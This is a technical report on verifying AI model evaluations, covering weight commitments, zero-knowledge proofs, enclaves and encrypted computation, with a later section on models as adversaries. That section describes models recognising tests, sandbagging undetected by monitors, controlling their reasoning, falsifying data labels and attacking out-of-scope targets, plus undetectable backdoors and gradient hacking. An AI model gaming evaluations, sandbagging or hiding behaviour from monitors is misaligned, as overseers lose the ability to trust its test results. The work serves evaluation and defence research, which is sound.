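A prototype runs the full procedure in a real enclave. In its example, a user uploads some of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The auditor checks that the question follows the agreed rules, and the company receives only total counts. The prototype does not yet protect real secrets, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. Nobody with a real interest in breaking it has tested it.

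## Checking that the right model was tested and the score is true

A developer could pass a safety test by swapping the model it sells for a more cautious one that refuses anything risky. Cryptographers call this input substitution. Even a joint computation that is secure against malicious parties doesn't prevent it, because each party still chooses its own input. The evaluator can do it too, for example by replacing the agreed test with a harder one.

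The developer can also switch models after the test. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that, to save money, companies may serve smaller models than users expect. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that particular weights produced the score and that customers' answers come from the same weights.

### Fixing the weights and checking the service

The evaluator can get this evidence in three steps:

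1. Before the test, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights. This proves only that it had settled on some set of weights by that date.
2. With the score, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation report. This shows that the committed weights scored 712 on this test, though a true score can still mislead if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.
3. After the test, the evaluator uses the service like any other customer. It then picks some of the answers at random and asks for proof that the committed weights produced them.

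The simplest commitment is a hash of the weights together with a secret random string. Without the random string, anyone could hash the public models and check whether the "secret" model is one of them. Zero-knowledge proofs need a more complex commitment, which takes longer to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about 17 to 19 minutes for the example model. The developer has to compute the commitment once per version of the model.

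A fairly small number of spot checks can expose frequent cheating. Suppose the service secretly sends a tenth of its requests to another model. The chance that k random checks all miss this is 0.9^k, which falls below 1% at 44 checks. If the service diverts only one request in a hundred, the evaluator needs 459 checks for the same confidence. The developer must not be able to tell which requests the evaluator will check, or it could use the committed model only for those.

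Many changes to a service leave the commitment intact, and some that break it are legitimate.

| Change after the test | Are the weights still the committed ones? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | No | A new commitment and a new test |
| Quantisation (fewer bits per weight) | No | A test of the smaller version, or proof that the developer derived it from the tested weights |
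| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Yes | A commitment to the prompt as well |
| New filter on requests or answers | Yes | A proof that covers the filter |
| Routing some requests to another model | Only for some requests | Random checks, or commitments to every model and to the routing rule |

The link between the tested model and the deployed one is weakest for system prompts and filters. A developer could run the test with instructions to refuse every dangerous request and drop them the next day, and any later proof that the committed weights produced an answer would still be valid. Fine-tuning is easier to detect but harder to deal with, because developers update their models often and a broken commitment doesn't show whether the change was trivial or dangerous.

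Developers have their own reasons to want such checks. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions protection against insiders who tamper with a model. It also quotes Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that can attribute outputs to a specific set of weights.

### Turning a network into equations

To prove an answer in zero knowledge, the developer records every number in the computation and proves that the numbers obey certain rules. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, arrange the numbers in a grid and use three types of rule: two cells must be equal, a row's cells must satisfy a polynomial equation, or a row's cells must appear together in a fixed lookup table. For example, the multiplication y = w·x becomes the equation y − w·x = 0, and an exponential, which softmax needs, becomes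 a lookup in a table of inputs and outputs.

The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so the developer has to scale up fractions and round the results. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, it supplies a remainder r such that

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 17/5 = 3.4, the correct answer b = 3 gives 39 = 30 + 9, so r = 9, which is allowed. A developer that claimed 4 would need r = −1, which becomes p − 1 modulo p and is too large to pass the range check. Earlier systems always rounded down, which reduced accuracy. On one small image classifier, switching to rounding to the nearest integer raised accuracy from 59.1% to 70.4%.

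Small primes make proofs faster but create another opportunity to cheat. If a sum exceeds the prime p, an equation can hold modulo p but be false for ordinary whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime just under 2^31, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2^29, so it adds limits that keep both sides of the equation below p.

Checking a proof should take far less work than running the model. Several systems achieve this with the sumcheck protocol. Wu, Homsi and Zhang set it out in full in *Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud*. For example, the developer might claim that the values of the polynomial f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1x_2 add up to 9 over the four ways of setting x_1 and x_2 to 0 or 1.

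1. The developer adds up f over both values of x_2 and sends the result, g_1(x_1) = 7x_1 + 1. The evaluator checks that g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The evaluator picks a random number, say 5, and calculates g_1(5) = 36. The developer sends g_2(x_2) = f(5, x_2) = 16x_2 + 10, and the evaluator checks that g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The evaluator picks another random number, say 3, and checks that g_2(3) = 58 equals f(5, 3).

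A developer that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so unless the evaluator happens to pick that point, the developer starts step 2 with another false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum over the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 table takes 24 rounds.

In a real proof, f depends on the secret weights, so in the last step the developer opens its commitment at the random point. Each opening reveals a little about the weights unless the developer masks it with random numbers. Solberg's system doesn't mask the openings, and he calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. With one proof per question, that is about 19 runs of the example test.

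### Audits of small models in 2024

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit for image classifiers and a small film recommender. The developer first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. A user then sends an audit function F, and the developer returns F(data, weights) with a proof. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Each proof was about 9 kilobytes, and checking it took 10 milliseconds. Proving one example for the recommender took 3 to 24 seconds.

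The costs below are estimates based on computing time and cloud prices.

| Audit | What it checks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Whether the recommender ranks an item lower than its model implies | $0.42 with 600 samples, $10.59 with 14,979 |
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a rightsholder's work | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | How the training images divide between groups | $108 |
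| Counterfactual | How recommendations would change with different inputs or settings, which requires training twice | $8,456 |

ZkAudit hides the weights and data but reveals the architecture, and the developer sees any test questions in the audit function F. If the developer committed to its weights before receiving the questions, it cannot have adapted the model to them, so the score is still sound. But the evaluator can't safely reuse the questions on the developer's next model.

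Wu and colleagues avoid showing the questions to anyone by having several servers jointly compute the result and the proof from secret shares. The model and data stay secret if at least one server is honest. A false result fails the check even if all the servers cheat, which ordinary joint computation doesn't guarantee. A three-layer network took 2.6 seconds, and LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, took 288 seconds. For matrix multiplication, the proof added only about 2% to the time, so most of the time goes to the joint computation.

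### Proofs for language models

An early estimate of the time needed to prove a language model's answer was far too high. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, and another 23 days for commitments. The calculation multiplies the 803 seconds that zkLLM takes for one pass through the model by 2,000, but one pass can cover every token of a finished answer. The developer also needs to commit to its weights only once.

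The table compares four systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The time per token for zkLLM assumes about 2,000 tokens per pass, as Solberg's comparison with his own system implies. The figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, also come from Solberg. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the figure for Llama-3 8B, but warns that the preprint behind it describes no experimental set-up and has not been peer-reviewed.

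| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | About 0.2 s (388 s per pass) | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Preprint (2025) | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 s on one processor core | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 s (92.5 s for 4,096 tokens) | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
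| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 s, in batches | 18.8 MB | Not given | Yes |

For the example test, zkLLM would need one pass per question, which would take about four and a half days on one GPU. The 1,000 proofs would take up 183 megabytes, and the evaluator could check them in about 40 minutes. FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens and by default proves only the next token after each window, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At 111 tokens per second, 1,000 windows would take 2.6 hours and produce 18.8 gigabytes of proofs. Those FlashProve figures are for a model 50 times the size of the one in the example.

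With 30 tokens per question and 100 per answer, the test comes to 130,000 tokens. At Sable's speed for a 32-billion-parameter model, that takes about 49 minutes and costs around $2 if many short answers can share a proof. An 8-billion-parameter model might take a quarter of that. Joint computation would take about two weeks for answers of this length, but it keeps the questions secret from the developer.

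Short texts don't always make proofs quick to produce. In tests of GPT-2, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that increasing the context eightfold, from 4 to 32 tokens, multiplied proving time by only about 1.8, so much of the proving time in that system must be fixed. Proof size can also reveal information about a model. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this by proving each half of a layer separately, with proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes whatever the layer's width, though the largest width it timed was 768, compared with 4,096 in the example model.

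The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the one most developers run. On GPUs, ordinary calculations with decimals can give different results depending on how the chip groups requests, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version and the original have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals, which would be up to 16 questions on the example test.

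A developer that proves answers from the whole-number version would also have to serve that version to customers, because the proof doesn't apply to the original model. Solberg built software to serve the whole-number version and found that it generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single user, but 21% more slowly for 32 users at once.

### A wrong result that contains the weights

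If nobody checks the computation, the evaluator may end up with the model. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) considers a third-party host that computes on data encrypted under the developer and evaluator's joint key. A dishonest host working with the evaluator can skip the test and return encrypted weights. The developer sees an ordinary-looking ciphertext and partially decrypts it with its own key. The evaluator then completes the decryption and reads the weights. The host and evaluator can repeat this until they have the whole model.

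Sperling and Kulkarni assume that the result is private, as in a medical diagnosis, so the developer may not look at it first. In a model evaluation, the developer could decrypt the score first and release only a whole number from 0 to 1,000. For private results, Sperling and Kulkarni propose a check that uses the many numbers packed into each ciphertext:

1. The developer reserves m of the ciphertext's slots for random inputs of its own, with a secret function similar to the model. It shuffles the slots so that the host can't tell which ones contain the check.
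2. The host computes on all the slots and returns the encrypted results.
3. The developer multiplies the results by secret random numbers and helps the evaluator decrypt this masked version. The evaluator sends back a hash of the values in the check slots.
4. The developer already knows those values. If the hash is right, it reveals the random numbers, and the evaluator can unmask its own result.

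If m slots are reserved and d are left for the evaluator, the chance of stealing k weights undetected is at most (d/(d + m))^k. Reserving two slots out of 1,024 uses 0.2% of the capacity. A thief then has at most a 1.5×10^−28 chance of taking all 32,768 weights of a small model undetected, but up to an 82% chance of taking 100 weights one at a time. Reserving half the slots limits the chance of taking ten weights to about 0.1%, but halves the capacity.

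The 0.2% doesn't include the extra multiplications for shuffling, and Sperling and Kulkarni give no running times. Some matrix multiplication methods also need rotations, which move numbers between slots, and this method doesn't support them. If the check fails, the developer can't tell whether the host or the evaluator cheated. A proof that the host did the right computation on the ciphertexts would be a more general solution, but Wu and colleagues regard such proofs as mainly theoretical for machine learning.

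### Receipts for later audits

Input substitution is also a problem when an audit happens long after a joint computation. Several banks might use MPC to train a credit model together, use it on customers, and face questions about one decision months later. A bank could then enter different data or a different model into the audit. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Arc, in which each party commits to its inputs at every stage. The customer gets the prediction along with a receipt of about 720 bytes that contains commitments and signatures. The audit checks what each party enters against the receipt and identifies any party that changes its input or stops the audit.

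Recomputing a hash of the weights inside MPC would be very slow, so Arc treats the weights x_1, …, x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial:

g(β) = x_1·β + x_2·β² + … + x_d·β^d.

The developer first commits to g, a polynomial whose coefficients are the model's weights. When the developer enters its weights for the audit, the parties choose a random β and compute g(β) from the secret shares, mostly without exchanging messages. The developer must then prove that the committed polynomial has the same value at β. For example, at β = 10 the weights 7 and 9 give 7·10 + 9·10² = 970, while 7 and 8 give 870. The polynomials for two different sets of d weights can have the same value at no more than d choices of β, which is a tiny fraction of the possible choices even for 8 billion weights. A random number added to g(β) keeps its value secret.

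Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc with three servers on models of up to 85 million parameters. Training the largest, a BERT language model, under semi-honest MPC took an estimated 5.4 days. Arc's checks added 11 minutes, compared with 1.1 days for hashing. For a single prediction, the checks took at least ten times as long as the prediction, but only seconds to minutes. The example model is 94 times larger than BERT, so its check might take hours, though the parties would need it only once for all 1,000 questions.

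Arc ties the audit to a prediction that a real customer received, which a one-off test does not do. Lycklama and colleagues implemented audits that check whether small changes to the input would alter that prediction, whether the model treats similar people alike, and which training data or features influenced the prediction.

### Proof, attestation or a second run

An enclave can provide the same link with less computation by hashing the weights as it loads them and including the hash in its attestation report. Alternatively, someone can rerun a random sample of the test questions and compare the new answers with the originals. That person needs the weights, so the developer must either trust them or confine the rerun to an enclave. The comparison must tolerate small numerical differences between honest runs, unless the service uses an exact version of the model.

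| Method | Cost | What the evaluator has to trust | What a cheating developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 41 to 50 times an ordinary run in Sable, even without hiding the weights | The cryptography and the proof software | Change a prompt or filter that the proof doesn't cover, or use another model for answers it doesn't have to prove |
| Attestation | A few per cent of extra running time | The chip maker, the reviewed software and everyone with physical access | Forge a report with a stolen key, especially if it hosts the machine |
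| Sampled re-execution | One ordinary run per sampled answer | Whoever repeats the run | Cheat outside the sample, or make changes too small to notice |

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a faster type of proof for open models. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals those along a randomly chosen path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof. A single path can miss a small change, so the method relies on repeated checks. It is unsuitable for a secret model because about half of each 3.4-megabyte proof consists of the model's weights and the data that authenticates them.

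For the test itself, attestation is the most practical method because it adds little time and can keep the questions secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to checking the deployed service, where the developer sees customers' requests anyway. Even with zkLLM, 44 spot checks on a model about the size of the example would take less than five hours on one GPU. The developer would have to serve the exact version of the model that it can generate proofs for, and keep a record of each request, including the system prompt, until the evaluator has chosen which answers to check.

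## When the model under test is itself the adversary

Suppose the developer enters the weights it committed to, the host runs the approved code, and a valid proof shows that the model refused 990 of the evaluator's 1,000 secret dangerous requests. The evaluator then has a correct score for the right model, but the model could still be unsafe to use if it answers differently when a prompt looks like a test.

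### A correct score for an unsafe model

Let P(M) be the property the evaluator cares about. For example, P(M) = 1 if the model would help with fewer than one in a million dangerous requests from real users, and 0 otherwise. Cryptography guarantees that the evaluation's output equals f(M) and reveals nothing more. A model is adversarial if f(M) looks good but P(M) is bad.

Every protocol can work perfectly on such a model, and the definitions of secrecy even prevent the evaluator from noticing the problem. Take a safe model M_0 and an unsafe model M_1 that both score 990. Because their permitted outputs are equal, a secure protocol must make them look alike. For any efficient procedure A that the evaluator uses to reach a verdict,

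|Pr[A clears M_0] − Pr[A clears M_1]| ≤ μ(λ),

where μ(λ) is negligible. An evaluator that clears the safe model 95% of the time also clears the unsafe one about 95% of the time. Its two error rates, for rejecting M_0 and for clearing M_1, add up to at least 1 − μ(λ), which is no better than tossing a coin. To do better, the evaluator needs outside knowledge of the models or a different f. Stronger encryption can't help, because the information that would separate the two models is part of what the encryption hides.

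A model is "strategic" here if it answers differently when a prompt looks like a test, and the difference changes the evaluation's result. The term doesn't imply a conscious plan. Ordinary training may produce this behaviour by accident, or someone may build it in. The table compares a strategic model with the human adversaries.

| Adversary | What it controls | What covers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
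| Curious evaluator | Its questions and its record of the run | Security against semi-honest parties | Whatever the permitted output reveals |
| Cheating developer | Its messages and the weights it enters | Security against malicious parties, plus a commitment to the weights | Committing to a model that already behaves differently in tests |
| Malicious host | The machines and the network | Encryption under keys the host lacks, or an attested enclave | Timing leaks, physical attacks on enclaves and refusal to run the test |
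| Strategic model | Its answer to every prompt | No definition, because the model counts as input data | A good f(M) with a bad P(M) |

### Faults that random prompts miss

An unsafe model can pass tests without recognising them. If a fault occurs on a fraction p of all inputs, 1,000 random prompts will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^1000. The table also shows how many prompts an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of triggering the fault, and how long they would take with one-token answers at the speeds given earlier for Llama2-7B.

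| Fraction of inputs with the fault | Chance that 1,000 prompts miss it | Prompts for a 95% chance of finding it | Time in an enclave | Time by joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 17 seconds | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 28 minutes | 4 days |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 3 million | 46 hours | 14 months |

Encryption makes the evaluation slower but doesn't change the chance that a test prompt triggers the fault. The one-in-a-million fault would still appear about 100 times a day in a service that answers 100 million requests a day. An evaluator that sees no fault in 1,000 random prompts can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault rate p is below about 0.3%.

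These calculations assume that test prompts are a random sample of real ones. A strategic model might fail on one real request in 100 but only one test prompt in a million. Users would then encounter the fault at the rate in the table's first row, while the evaluator's odds of finding it would be those in the last row. A fault triggered by one secret ten-token phrase is even harder to find, because a random ten-token string has about a 2^(−170) chance of matching it.

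### Evidence that models recognise tests

Researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

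They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one (AUROC). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

Li and colleagues measured what models can work out when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted. They also chose the questions separately for each model to bring out its best performance. The style of the AI model in a real-use record also affected the results, accounting for 11.25% of the variation in scores in one experiment, so they partially corrected for it.

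*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes of six models' internal activity could also separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes mention unprompted that they may be in a test. The table combines earlier figures cited by Li and colleagues with results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

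| Model | Setting | How often the reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Measurements by Anthropic during training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and setting | 41.1% |
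| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, at the maximum setting | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated continuations of OpenAI's internal coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same coding tasks | 9.6% |

Apollo's tests placed models in six artificial situations, while OpenAI had each model continue 54,218 real coding tasks with simulated tools. The rates were much lower on the coding tasks, which suggests that realistic material makes a test harder to recognise, although the two sets also differ in other ways. The rate in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%.

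A good score is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test, as Apollo's results illustrate. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days for its tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

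Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation. AISI notes that if Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. However, models from other developers had earlier caused real security incidents after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

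A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 recognise tests at significant rates and that this recognition is "not always verbalized". According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a second-hand summary, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated test recognition in Opus 4.8, but adds that this doesn't show the model is unsafe.

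### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its answer. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Sheshadri and colleagues measured the "compliance gap", the difference in how often a model complies with requests when it appears to be observed and when it doesn't. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that mentioning a test in written reasoning had little effect on behaviour.

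OpenAI checked whether test recognition could explain Astra's good results on the coding tasks. Across all tasks, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. So the tasks where a model mentioned a test don't explain the improvement, though the check can't rule out that Astra recognized tests without saying so.

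However, recognising a test can change how some models behave. The strongest evidence comes from several studies cited by Li and colleagues, including Anthropic's, in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, and safety-related behaviour changed. An evaluator can't assume that the effect is small in a new model, because the 25 models in the compliance study are already old and newer ones recognise tests more often.

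### Underperforming on purpose

A model can also deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities it has, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and found that it could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

Astra also has more control over that reasoning than its predecessors. In one set of trials, OpenAI asked models to follow rules about how they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the rules in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, while Astra did so in 60.9%.

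Most of these findings come from trials in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it has the ability but not how often it would use it without instructions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. In sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that could read both the model's reasoning and its actions caught almost all the sabotage.

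A double-blind test that releases only a total gives the evaluator none of this material. A model that can answer 712 questions correctly but deliberately answers only 400 correctly gets the same score as a model that can answer only 400. The parties could include a monitor in f that reads the reasoning inside the enclave and releases a second number, such as the count of suspicious runs. The enclave would not help the monitor detect sandbagging that it would otherwise miss.

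### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A person can also build a model to pass tests. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. The results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Someone with a secret key can slightly alter any input to make the backdoored classifier give the wrong answer.

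The first theorem covers an observer who can submit inputs and see outputs. If one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist, every classifier has a backdoored version that no such observer can distinguish from the original. Without the key, the observer cannot efficiently find any input on which the two versions differ.

An evaluator in a double-blind test is an observer of this kind, so asking more questions won't help it. The evaluator also can't reject the theorem's assumption that one-way functions exist, because the encryption and signatures that protect the test require them too. The theorem is about classifiers, but a language model's choice between refusing and helping is also a classification.

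The second theorem covers an observer who has all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as does much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The person planting the backdoor tampers only with the source of randomness, so a proof that the developer ran the agreed training on the agreed data wouldn't exclude such a backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers.

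*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second theorem doesn't cover networks with many layers. Later work has extended it in two directions:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains impractical. Even the honest models in this result have to contain obfuscated programs.
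- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an observer tell them apart. The backdoor does something different, however. It lets the key holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

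These results show that, for some kinds of network, an evaluator who has the weights may still miss a backdoor. None of them proves that someone could hide a backdoor from such an evaluator in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer.

Many attackers can't edit a model's weights directly and can only add misleading examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn. For the backdoor to work, training must teach the model to recognise the trigger from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples of its own can run the same training and get a model that also recognises the trigger.

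Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and representative trigger examples, which may be very hard to find. In a double-blind test, the evaluator normally has neither. The proof also doesn't cover a developer that writes a backdoor directly into its own weights, and the developer is the party most able to edit them.

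### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results.

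For example, to add 417 and 250 modulo 1,000 with u = 388, the program computes 417 + 388 = 805 and 250 − 388 = 862, then 805 + 862 = 667. This equals 417 + 250, although P never received that pair. If someone has rigged P to fail on that pair, the random inputs will probably avoid the fault. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if P is wrong on 15% of random inputs.

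This method needs only the model's outputs, so it could work on a hidden model. But it requires the correct answers to have a known structure. The 2024 proofs cover correct answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with a few strong repeating patterns. Nobody has shown a similar structure for free-form text. An evaluator can rephrase a dangerous request, but can't split it into random questions whose answers add up to the right response.

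The 2022 paper proposes adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's outputs. This removes the backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input. The 2024 paper argues that this can fail because a malicious developer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input, so the noisy versions also give wrong answers. It also describes work by Paul Christiano and colleagues that models defence as a game in which the attacker chooses the function but the trigger is chosen at random. In this game, defence is possible for some classes of functions but not others.

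### When behavioural tests deserve trust

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Evan Hubinger, 2023) describes what an evaluator has to assume for different kinds of tests. It separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try.

| Kind of test | What the evaluator has to assume | What it can measure |
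|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | The model isn't gaming the test | Capability or alignment |
| Reinforcement learning on the task, then a test | The model doesn't avoid the successful actions that training would reward ("exploration hacking") | Mainly capability |
| Training on examples from the same source as the test questions | The model doesn't manipulate how training changes it ("gradient hacking") | Capability |
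| Understanding the model's internal workings | Not yet known | Possibly alignment |

Hubinger expects prompts alone to become unreliable because a model can treat every situation as a test unless it sees very strong evidence otherwise. In an example he takes from Christiano, a model could wait to misbehave until it sees the factors of a huge number that nobody has been able to factor. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but an evaluator couldn't produce them to make a test look real.

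Training a model on correct answers should stop it from sandbagging, or deliberately answering wrongly. Reinforcement learning is less reliable because it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Gradient hacking would require a model to predict in detail how training would change it, so Hubinger would trust tests that train the model on matching examples until models are well beyond human ability.

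The assumption behind prompt-only tests may still hold for many models, as the small compliance gaps in 20 of the 25 models suggest. An evaluator can also suppress a model's internal signals of test recognition, as in the experiments above, and see whether its answers change. This doesn't require a full understanding of the model, but the evaluator may miss some of the relevant signals.

Hubinger also wrote in 2023 that capability tests were enough for now, because most models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI classifies Astra as having reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, because a capability test can no longer show that the model is safe to release. The decision to release such a model depends on safeguards and on alignment tests, which Hubinger had no reliable way to do.

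### What secrecy gives and takes away

Hiding the prompts stops the developer from training on them or writing special instructions for them. The model still processes every prompt, however, and may detect from the style that it is being tested.

Secrecy could make a test harder for the model to recognise, because organisations such as hospitals and banks might use real records in a double-blind test that they can't show to a developer. Prompts based on real work are harder to recognise than invented scenarios, if the low recognition rates on OpenAI's coding tasks are a guide. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, the model wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

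But secrecy can prevent the evaluator from investigating strategic behaviour. After a score of 990 out of 1,000, a careful evaluator would want to read the ten failures, reword the prompts, ask follow-up questions and examine the model's internal activity. If f was fixed in advance to output only the total score, the evaluator can do none of this. Each follow-up requires another approved function and uses more of the output budget, and access to internals requires the special architectures described earlier.

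Retraining is easier to reconcile with secrecy because it can be part of f. The enclave could train a copy of the model on 500 of the evaluator's questions, test it on the other 500, release one score and erase the copy. The function is then

f(M) = Score(Train(M, D_1), D_2),

where D_1 and D_2 are the two halves of the test. The output still carries at most about nine bits, and the test needs only the third assumption in Hubinger's table. The developer would have to allow training on dangerous material, and 500 examples may be too few to bring out a hidden ability. Joint computation is a poor alternative, since it would take days to train even a small model like BERT.

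Hiding the test prompts from the developer is probably worth the loss of access if the model shows little sign of gaming tests. But if the model mentions being tested in half of its runs, an evaluator would learn more by inspecting its internals, retraining it and asking follow-up questions, even though the developer could see part of the test.

### Encrypting a model to confine it

Some researchers have also proposed using encryption to protect the world from a dangerous program. In 2010, Paul Christiano suggested running an untrusted AI system under homomorphic encryption, in what he called a cryptographic box. The key would be kept on a separate machine, and the person holding it would decide which part of the result to decrypt. The program could then influence people only through the decrypted part.

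Confidential evaluation usually aims to protect a model's weights from the people who read its output. In a cryptographic box, a short output protects those readers from the model. A ten-bit test score is too short to carry a persuasive message, but the model still controls the score, so the box doesn't make the score any more truthful.

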